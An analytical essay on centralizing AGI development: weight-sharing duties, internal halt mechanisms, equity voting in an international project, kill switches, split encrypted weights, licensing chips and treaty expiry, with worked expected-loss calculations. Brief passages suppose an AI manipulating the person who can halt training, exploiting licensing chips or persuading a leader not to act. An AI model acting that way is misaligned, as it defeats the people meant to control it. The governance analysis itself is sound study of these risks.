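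### Duties to share access and weights

Hadshar and Davidson's proposed duty to sell weights uses a ratio, covering models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of the leader's best. A simpler rule would cover any weights more than a year old, but it would fail when progress sped up:

| Growth in the leader's effective compute | Delay under the tenfold rule | Gap under the one-year rule |
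|---|---|---|
| 14-fold a year | 10 to 11 months | 14-fold |
| 100-fold a year | 6 months | 100-fold |
| 10,000-fold a year | 3 months | 10,000-fold |

The first row uses the growth rate from *Meek Models*, and the others show what might happen if AI automated AI research. In that case, a one-year rule would leave everyone else with nearly useless models, while the tenfold rule would keep the gap in effective compute constant.

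To enforce the ratio, a regulator would have to know how good the project's algorithms were. If the project secretly made its training ten times as efficient, it could hand over models that seemed to meet the rule while the true gap was a hundredfold. Inspectors would therefore need access to unreleased models and the research behind them.

The duty also works less well for a single project than for the leading project among several, the case Hadshar and Davidson had in mind. With several projects, a rival laboratory could use the weights as a starting point for its own frontier model. If the law allowed only one project to pre-train, buyers could run and adapt an older model but could not build a better one.

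A central project could provide cheap access to its models more easily than it could share their weights, but it could also withdraw that access more easily. Because a monopoly could keep its best models for itself, a regulator would have to control both the price and the quality of what the project sold. If the project became strong enough to defy the regulator, customers who only had access would lose it, while anyone holding weights would keep the last model they received. Those weights might help them for a few months, until the project was too far ahead.

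### Checks inside the project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse describes limits an American government project might place on its own power. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever effective compute grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous capability. An employee who disagreed with a safety decision could anonymously take the dispute to a panel through a representative.

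Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord. The request would go to one designated person, who would be kept away from the model so that the model could not manipulate them. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order a halt.

Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts legal authority over the project. The developers would have to present evidence that the next step was safe before and after pre-training, before using a model internally, and before giving it new permissions. They could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved.

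Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing the board the same way as the one that oversees American nuclear weapons facilities. The president nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. If an AI board of five needed four votes to proceed, one party's members could not approve a dangerous model alone.

These features, which include a limit on how much AI may speed up the project's research, would be valuable against accidents. The limit is there because human oversight has to keep up. If research went 30 times faster, a team of 20 reviewers might have to grow to 600. The features offer weaker protection against a president who wants to misuse the project. The president would nominate the board and command the armed forces, and an employee who halted a training run could lose their job the next day.

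Hastings-Woodhouse says concentration of power is outside the scope of her report, but she wants the project to plan for a coup by insiders. She notes that stopping one might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. That plan could work against a rogue laboratory director as long as the army was still stronger than the project's AI. It would do little if the person giving orders to the army was also leading the coup.

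### Votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

An international project would add enforcers whom the president could not dismiss. MacAskill's proposal, in the Forethought note on an international project, has nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. He divides its equity as follows:

- 52% for the United States;
- 15% for the other eight founders together;
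- 10% for countries in good standing, meaning those that do not train frontier models without permission or attack members;
- 23% for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals.

Votes follow equity, and most decisions need a simple majority. The United States, with 52% of the votes, could therefore win any ordinary vote even if every other shareholder opposed it. MacAskill intends this because he thinks the United States would not join otherwise and because a single controlling shareholder would make decisions faster. The other shareholders would have real influence only over major decisions, which need two thirds of the votes. These include choosing the company that builds the AI, setting limits on the AI's values, deploying a model, releasing its weights and amending the treaty.

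With all 100 percentage points voting, the United States would need another 14.7 points to reach two thirds. But companies and individuals may buy equity without getting votes. If only voting equity counts, the American share depends on who buys the 23 points:

| Who buys the 23 points | Points that vote | US share of votes | Points the US needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries buy all of them | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
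| Countries buy 13, companies 10 | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| Countries buy 1, companies 22 | 78 | 66.7% | None |
| Companies buy all of them | 77 | 67.5% | None |

The United States could thus make every major decision alone if companies bought at least 22 of the 23 points. The table includes the 10 points reserved for countries as votes, though MacAskill does not make clear whether countries can vote with them. If they could not, and companies bought everything for sale, the American share would be 52/67, or about 78%.

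The problem could arise on the project's first day. The project would sell the 23 points in stages, so all of them would be unsold at the start, and the United States would already hold 52 of 77 voting points. Turning away a country that wants to invest is also a major decision, so the United States could use its initial two-thirds majority to exclude the governments whose votes would dilute its own. It could also use that majority to amend the treaty.

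MacAskill's summary contains a rule that would prevent this. Major decisions would also need the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, so the United States would have to persuade five of the other eight, and any four could block it. However, the voting clause of the draft treaty in his appendix omits this rule and requires only two thirds of the vote share. The omission may be an oversight, since MacAskill presents the note as unfinished and expects many details to be wrong. It matters because when the United States has two thirds of the votes, the founders' consent is the only voting check left.

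Negotiators could easily restore the founders' rule. They could also count non-voting and unsold shares toward the two-thirds threshold, so that the United States always needed 14.7 points from others. The founders' rule is stronger because it does not depend on who buys shares.

Some of the smaller partners could also be left without a seat on the board of governors, because only countries that provide more than 1% of the investment would have one. If the eight smaller founders divided their 15 points according to the size of their economies, New Zealand would hold about 0.2% and have no seat. A country whose only equity came from the reserved 10 points would have invested nothing, so it would not have a seat either.

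Bostrom suggests limiting foreign shareholdings in an AGI company to perhaps 20% for any one country, which would stop a single foreign government from buying control. But his model also allows different classes of share, and in his illustration some shares carry one vote and others carry 1,000. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the owners of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. A limit on ownership therefore does little to prevent one country from gaining control unless it also applies to votes.

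### Kill switches and divided weights

Even a perfect voting rule would not stop a government from ignoring a vote it lost. MacAskill therefore proposes two physical checks against the United States taking over the project. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that decrypting them would require two thirds of the founders to agree. The draft treaty also leaves out both checks.

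Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* names Shamir's secret sharing as a method for dividing model weights. The method can also split the key that decrypts them. To let any two people recover the key together, it encodes the key as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis and gives each person a different point on the line. Two points determine the line and so reveal the key, but one point reveals nothing, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. If six of nine founders must agree, the method uses a curve that takes six points to determine, so five founders together would learn nothing about the key.

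This protects a stored model very well. But to run a model, a data centre normally has to decrypt its weights, and whoever controls the building might then copy them. Secure chips could make copying harder. Without them, the founders would have a veto over the first use of a model but much less control over later uses, and a government that had used the model to design a better one would no longer need the original.

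Kill switches would work for longer, but the founders would have to decide how many leaders it takes to use one. Suppose that any one of the nine leaders can shut down the project, and that each has a 1% chance a year of doing so by mistake or for selfish reasons. The chance of a needless shutdown would then be 8.6% a year. Requiring six of the nine to agree would almost remove that danger, but any four could then protect an abusive project by refusing. Bostrom raises a similar possibility, in which a set number of parties could together disable critical hardware remotely. He adds that countries hosting a company's data centres could seize them as a last resort.

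MacAskill suspects that the United States would reject kill switches and offers a milder version, in which each founder would own a fraction of the chips and could destroy only its own. If founders owned chips in proportion to their equity, the eight besides the United States could together destroy about 22% of the chips, leaving the United States with the other 78%. That would be an expensive protest but would not stop a takeover.

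Remote switches also conflict with security. Hastings-Woodhouse wants data centres disconnected from outside networks to prevent theft, which she says rules out a remote shutdown. In her plan, even the president has to go through a person on site to shut one down. "Offline licensing", one of the technologies she discusses for verifying treaties, might resolve the conflict. A chip would stop working without a valid licence, which a courier could presumably deliver by hand. She reports that such hardware may take several years to develop and deploy.

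A licence that expires would be harder for a strong project to evade than a switch, because the overseers could withhold the next licence and would not have to act in time. The AI Futures Project's plan for a deal between the United States and China relies on this idea. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. China would have a much stronger motive than an ally to cut off an American project that broke the rules.

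A critic of the AI Futures plan objects that it describes how each country could destroy the other's computing power, but contains almost nothing about how the two countries would jointly decide what to permit. This gap is serious because a government would hesitate to destroy its own AI industry over a small violation. A project could then expand its power through many small violations, none bad enough to justify that destruction.

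No switch would restrain a project forever. A sufficiently capable AI might find a flaw in the licensing chips, persuade a leader not to act, or help build a factory for chips without controls. The switch would stay effective longest if outsiders also controlled the supply of new chips and inspectors could find an unlicensed data centre before it was finished.

### Expiry dates and exits

A time limit could end a monopoly before it became too powerful for these controls. The members of MacAskill's interim treaty would replace it within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If necessary, a committee of experts would decide when the project had reached AGI.

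Five years after AGI could be far too late, because if progress became explosive once AGI arrived, the United States might no longer need its partners' money or chips by the time negotiations began. The draft also does not specify what happens if the members miss the deadline, so the interim terms could continue, as they have for the smallpox stocks. A safer treaty would end the ban on outside frontier training automatically unless the founders renewed it, and would set the expiry date before AGI. Courts could enforce the expiry while the project still obeyed them, but rivals would also need chips and experienced staff to train frontier models.

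A date could also arrive before anyone knew whether it was the right one. The International AGI Project Series instead suggests that the United States pause frontier development for a month when AI crosses certain capability thresholds, and call other countries together to draft treaties. A month is very little time for a treaty, and the series leaves unclear whether enforcement would work.

Members who disliked the result might want to leave, but MacAskill's draft has no withdrawal clause. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, quoted by Finke, generally allows withdrawal from a treaty without such a clause only if every party consents, the parties meant to allow it, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A founder could therefore remain legally bound to a project it no longer trusted. Even a right to leave would restrain the project only if the departing country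 could take something valuable with it.

The international cap on training compute that Finke studies would also need a way to end. None of the comparable treaties he surveys, on subjects from nuclear arms to the ozone layer, set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. He grades possible conditions for raising the cap on whether they track the real risk, whether everyone can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve, and whether they have worked before. These are four of his seven candidates:

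| Condition for raising the cap | Tracks the risk | Verifiable | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |

Finke recommends a five-year term for the treaty, during which a new organization would propose conditions for raising the cap. If the governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. A country could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He chose four months because that is about how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build, so members could respond if an outsider began catching up.

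Some advocates of a pause would make a global project one of the conditions for ending it. Finke takes his cap from work on a proposal that includes this condition in an earlier version he cites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) develops that proposal. A global project could spend more on safety without fearing competitors, and governments could keep restricting it. But Finke warns that it could become powerful compared with any one member, so few governments might want to create it. The condition might then never be met, and a temporary cap would become permanent. If the treaty required a particular country to join the project, that country could keep the cap in place by refusing.

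Creating the project would not show that AI had become safe. Its managers would still have to decide when to train more powerful models, and everyone outside the project would remain under the cap. A pause that at first barred every country from building superintelligence could end by allowing one organization to build it, without any tested way to restrain that organization.

Ending a pause all at once is also risky. Forethought's article on dry tinder warns that a deal could allow a fast intelligence explosion that would not otherwise have happened, for example if chips piled up during the deal and it then collapsed. Finke adds that developers confident the treaty would lapse could prepare to speed up before it expired, so governments might have to extend the limits to cover those preparations. The agreement he has in mind would raise the cap in steps, so governments could stop if one went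 badly.

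## A worked calculation and the assumptions that decide it

Voting rules, kill switches and expiry dates matter to the case for centralizing because they change how likely the bad outcomes are. To weigh a lower risk of AI takeover against a higher risk of entrenched control, an analyst needs a common unit. The simplest is the share of the future's value that each outcome would destroy. The expected loss under any arrangement is then

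*L* = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *c*

Each *p* is the probability of one bad outcome and each *v* is the share of the future's value it would destroy. The last term, *c*, covers ordinary drawbacks such as higher prices and slower medical research. The outcomes must be mutually exclusive, or the sum would count some futures twice. If a dictator seized power and then lost it to AI, for example, the analyst would have to count that future under only one outcome.

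### The break-even point

All the figures in this example are invented. A point is 1% of the future's value, and *d* is the share that entrenched control would destroy.

| Outcome | Share of value lost | Several companies | Single project | Change in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 1 | 10% | 8% | −2 points |
| Catastrophic misuse | 0.5 | 3% | 2% | −0.5 points |
| Entrenched control | *d* | 4% | 8% | +4*d* points |
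| Ordinary costs | | 0 | 0.2 points | +0.2 points |

The project gains 2.5 points and loses 4*d* + 0.2, so it breaks even when *d* = (2.5 − 0.2)/4 = 0.575, meaning that entrenched control would destroy 57.5% of the future's value. Someone who estimates that loss at 50% would calculate a net gain of 0.3 points from the project, while someone who estimates it at 80% would calculate a net loss of 0.9 points.

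Solving the same equation for the added probability of entrenched control gives a break-even point. If entrenched control would destroy half the future's value, the project is worthwhile as long as it raises that probability by less than 4.6 percentage points. If entrenched control would destroy all of it, the limit is 2.3 points. Regulators often use break-even points when they cannot quantify one effect of a rule. The method doesn't supply the missing number, but people then only have to argue about whether it is above or below the threshold.

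The entry for entrenched control is easy to overstate, because a project can concentrate power without anyone keeping it for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that showing power is concentrated does not establish permanent disempowerment without also explaining how that influence becomes harmful and why attempts to correct it fail. The 8% in the example might combine an 80% chance that the project gains overwhelming power, a 20% chance that someone then abuses it, and a 50% chance that courts, elections and other countries fail to stop them. If better checks halved the chance of that failure, the chance of entrenched control would fall to 4%, the same as with several companies.

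### Changing one input at a time

Halving or doubling each input in turn shows which ones matter:

| Input | Value in the example | Break-even if halved | Break-even if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in the chance of AI takeover | 2 points | 32.5% | Above 100% |
| Rise in the chance of entrenched control | 4 points | Above 100% | 28.8% |
| Cut in the chance of misuse | 1 point | 51.3% | 70% |
| Ordinary costs | 0.2 points | 60% | 52.5% |

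A break-even point above 100% means that the project would be worthwhile even if entrenched control were as bad as AI takeover. Changing the estimate of either the cut in takeover risk or the rise in the risk of entrenched control can push the break-even point above 100%, while changing the ordinary costs barely affects it. Both estimates could also be wrong at once. If the project cut takeover risk by only one point and raised the risk of entrenched control by eight, the break-even point would be about 16%.

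The starting levels of risk do not affect the result. A fall in takeover risk from 50% to 48% would give the same break-even point as a fall from 10% to 8%. The levels matter only if a merger removes a fixed proportion of the risk, such as the fifth in the example. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, puts the chance of AI takeover at 7% if strong international cooperation allows ten years of heavy investment in safety, and at 75% if hardly anyone makes an effort. Removing a fifth of the risk would cut it by 1.4 points in the first case, which would lower the break-even point to 42.5%, and by 15 points in the second, which would justify the project however bad entrenched control was.

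Greenblatt's figures compare amounts of safety effort and political will, so they don't show what a merger would do. But they suggest that someone who expects governments to cooperate well without a merger should expect it to help much less.

### Well-designed and badly designed projects

The example treats the single project as one thing, although its effects would depend heavily on who designed it. Suppose that a competent government would design a project well and also regulate companies well, while an incompetent one would do both badly. With entrenched control destroying half the future's value and the same ordinary costs as before, the losses might be:

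| Arrangement | AI takeover | Misuse | Entrenched control | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-regulated companies | 8% | 2% | 3% | 10.5 points |
| Well-designed project | 6% | 2% | 5% | 9.7 points |
| Badly regulated companies | 12% | 4% | 5% | 16.5 points |
| Badly designed project | 10% | 3% | 14% | 18.7 points |

If the two kinds of government are equally likely, the companies' risks average to those in the first example, with an expected loss of 13.5 points. Compared with that average, the well-designed project looks 3.8 points better and the badly designed one 5.2 points worse. An analyst who used 13.5 points as a fixed baseline would favour a merger whenever the chance of a good design was above 58%.

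The comparison should assume the same government in both cases, because good versions of both arrangements depend on its competence, as Hadshar and Davidson point out in their Forethought paper. A competent government would do only 0.8 points better with a merged project than by regulating companies, while an incompetent one would do 2.2 points worse. The merger is then worthwhile only if the chance of a competent government is above 73%.

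### When averting one disaster leaves room for another

A future without AI takeover still faces other risks. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents this as a dilemma, since some group of people will probably control an AGI that does not take over, and that would give them unprecedented power.

The effect is small in the first example. Of every 100 futures, 90 avoid takeover, and 4 of those 90 (4.4%) end in entrenched control. Preventing takeover in two more futures would therefore raise the probability of entrenched control by about 0.09 percentage points. The effect is much larger if takeover is likely. If a measure cut takeover risk from 60% to 20%, and a quarter of the futures without takeover ended in entrenched control, the chance of such control would double from 10% to 20%, even though the project had made abuse no easier.

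The futures saved from takeover may also be unusually dangerous, because in them very powerful AI reliably obeys somebody. If half of them ended in entrenched control that destroyed half their value, a two-point cut in takeover risk would be worth only 1.5 points.

The disasters may also happen at different times. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that several independent catastrophes are possible, some long after AGI arrives, and that solving alignment removes only the risk of takeover by a misaligned system. The probabilities in the sum therefore need to cover the same period. Adding a five-year risk of takeover to a hundred-year risk of dictatorship would overstate the relative importance of dictatorship.

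### The value of waiting

A government that merges its laboratories may be unable to separate them again, but if it waits, it can usually still merge them later. Economists call the right to decide later a "real option". *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms adopt AI, summarizes the standard result that a firm should generally require more than a positive expected value before committing to an irreversible investment with an uncertain payoff.

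The figures for good and bad projects show why. Suppose the chance of a competent government is 80%. Merging now would bring an expected gain of 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 2.2 = 0.2 points, so it passes the break-even test. But if the country could learn by waiting two years which kind of government it had, it could merge only in the good case, for an expected gain of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 points. That is 0.44 points more than merging now, because waiting avoids the expected harm from the bad project. Even if the delay reduced the gain by 0.1 points, waiting would still be much better than merging now.

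The break-even calculation should count this value as a loss from acting now. In the first example, giving up an option worth 0.34 points, net of the losses from delay, would lower the break-even point from 57.5% to 49%.

The value of waiting depends on how much people would learn. If the evidence after two years were right only four times in five, waiting would be worth 0.22 points instead of 0.44. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) distinguishes what people learn as time passes from what they learn only by scaling a technology up. Waiting might show whether regulators can restrain companies and how quickly AI is improving, but only a merger would show how the merged project's leaders behaved, and by then it might be too late to stop them. A limited trial, such as the pilot training run Belfield proposes, would reveal something about the partners but little about how they would act with a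 decisive lead.

Making the merger reversible would reduce the value of waiting. If the government could dissolve a bad project after only a tenth of the harm had occurred, merging now would be worth about 0.6 points, slightly more than waiting. Forethought's note on world government recommends an explicitly interim arrangement because designing a good permanent government for a world with AGI is very hard, and people would do it better later, after more thought and with AGI's help. The *AI 2040* plan, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, would also keep "the whole thing reversible", but by slowing down.

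Waiting can also be irreversible, because a catastrophe might happen in the meantime or one company might become too strong for the government to take over. According to research cited in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, a delayed decision is a real option only if the right to act later is credible, the possible loss is limited and there will be a meaningful choice to make. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler et al., 2026) applies a similar problem, the Collingridge dilemma, to AI. Early on, governments can change a technology's course but don't know its effects, and by the time they know, changing course is hard. The cost of delay should include the expected harm from a catastrophe or a lost chance to act.

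### Disagreement about what is lost

Two people can accept every probability in the first example and still reach opposite verdicts, so better forecasts of AI would not settle their disagreement. Suppose one cares mainly about people alive today, and thinks that misuse would destroy 50% of what matters and entrenched control would destroy 30%. For that person, the project is 1.1 points better than several companies. The other cares mainly about the distant future and expects humanity to recover from most misuse, so puts the loss from misuse at 5% and the loss from entrenched control at 80%, and ignores the ordinary costs because they are temporary. For that person, the project is 1.15 points worse.

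Much of the calculation concerns whether dictatorship is nearly as bad as extinction. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that under a stable global totalitarian regime, humanity could lose most of its expected value even if a successful revolution remained possible but very unlikely. For instance, if a regime would destroy 90% of the future's value by lasting permanently, a 10% chance that it fell early and did no lasting damage would only reduce the expected loss to 81%.

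The scale can also fail. If a regime caused enough suffering to be worse than an empty future, its loss would be greater than 1. If AI systems that took over had lives worth caring about, the loss from takeover might be less than 1. Halving that loss would have the same effect as halving the reduction in takeover risk.

Averaging the two verdicts would produce nearly a tie only if both people measured value on the same scale. Someone who thinks the distant future holds a million times more value than the present would dominate any average that used their units. An analyst can help most by showing the result for each set of values separately.

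### What a panel of experts estimated

The largest recent source of probabilities is a survey by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, but experts rated only those they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years.

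A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as global democratic collapse. The experts gave separate estimates for business as usual and for a future in which organizations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks:

| Source of catastrophe | Business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations |
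|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0% to 21.6%) | 7% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1% to 24.8%) | 11% |

The 16.6% and 18.0% figures describe the same future, in which companies race while power becomes more concentrated, so the lower figure for competition doesn't show that competition is safer than centralization. The 18% is the experts' estimate of the danger from power centralization if things go on as they are, so it counts as part of the risk of having several companies. The worked example needs the difference a merger would make, but the survey doesn't provide it, because nobody asked the experts what would happen if a government merged the laboratories.

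The fall from 16.6% to 7% doesn't measure the effect of centralizing either. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the mitigations only briefly, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. They did not ask which policies would work. The two risks seem to differ in how easily ordinary policy could reduce them, and one expert called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk". If it is that persistent, there is reason to worry about adding to it, but the study can't show how much a merger would add.

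The survey's definitions do not match the example's outcomes. Its definition of power centralization includes unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a $100 billion loss would be a tiny share of the future's value. Saeri and colleagues suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be comparable to more than 100 million deaths rather than one million. They did not estimate the chance of two catastrophes happening together, so adding the figures would count some futures twice.

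The levels may also be too high. Experts on a danger tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than skilled forecasters do, and people worried about AI may have been more willing to take part. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, though one of them used a threshold of 800 million deaths.

A smaller Delphi study is more relevant because it concerns measures. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 American experts on the most promising ways to lower the chance of a catastrophe, because the effectiveness of such measures remains uncertain.

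### Models of the effect itself

No published model estimates the net effect of centralizing AI development, with both the catastrophes it might prevent and the entrenched control it might cause. The closest is Gan's model of racing laboratories, which gives the chance of catastrophe for different numbers of them:

| Arrangement | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Four or five racing laboratories | 81% |
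| Three racing laboratories | 75% |
| Two racing laboratories | 53% |
| Three under a common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 47% |
| Three under a common rule, with no limit on delay | 6% |

In this model, a laboratory accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the danger enough. Three racing laboratories require a reduction 33 times as large as they would under a common rule, and two require a reduction 20 times as large.

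Gan calls these numbers illustrative, but taken at face value they make centralization look far better than the invented example does. Going from three laboratories to two removes 22 percentage points of risk. If a catastrophe would destroy all value and entrenched control would destroy half of it, that reduction would outweigh any rise of less than 44 points in the risk of entrenched control. When Gan recalibrates the model so that three racing laboratories face a 25% risk instead of 75%, a common rule lowers the risk to about 4%, and the largest reduction that coordination can achieve falls from 69 points to 21.

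Gan's formula implies that merging all the laboratories would leave the same 6% risk as a common rule, because a laboratory with no rivals would accept delay on the same terms as several bound by the rule. The choice between a merger and a rule would then depend on entrenched control, which the model leaves out. Both would also require more than four years of delay, which a government worried about China might not accept.

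Fudenberg and Koh calculate limits on the chance of disaster when two firms respond to each other, but they also leave out concentrated power. *The Economics of p(doom)* examines how much existential risk a benevolent planner would accept for faster growth, and finds that even a low risk is worth paying to reduce. That finding helps an analyst value a cut in takeover risk, but the analyst would still need to know how much a merger would reduce that risk. The tool that Carvão and colleagues built for comparing AI policies does not provide that estimate, because it scores how strongly a text emphasizes goals such as safety or antitrust, not whether the policy would work.

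Danger makes rivals slow down in Fudenberg and Koh's model if the risk is high enough, but not in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), where the catastrophe hurts every player equally and so cancels out of their decisions about when to deploy. If Fudenberg and Koh are right about today's companies, some of the caution that people expect from a merger would happen without one. In the worked example, if half of the two-point cut in takeover risk would have happened anyway, the project would break even only if entrenched control destroyed no more than 32.5% of the future's value.
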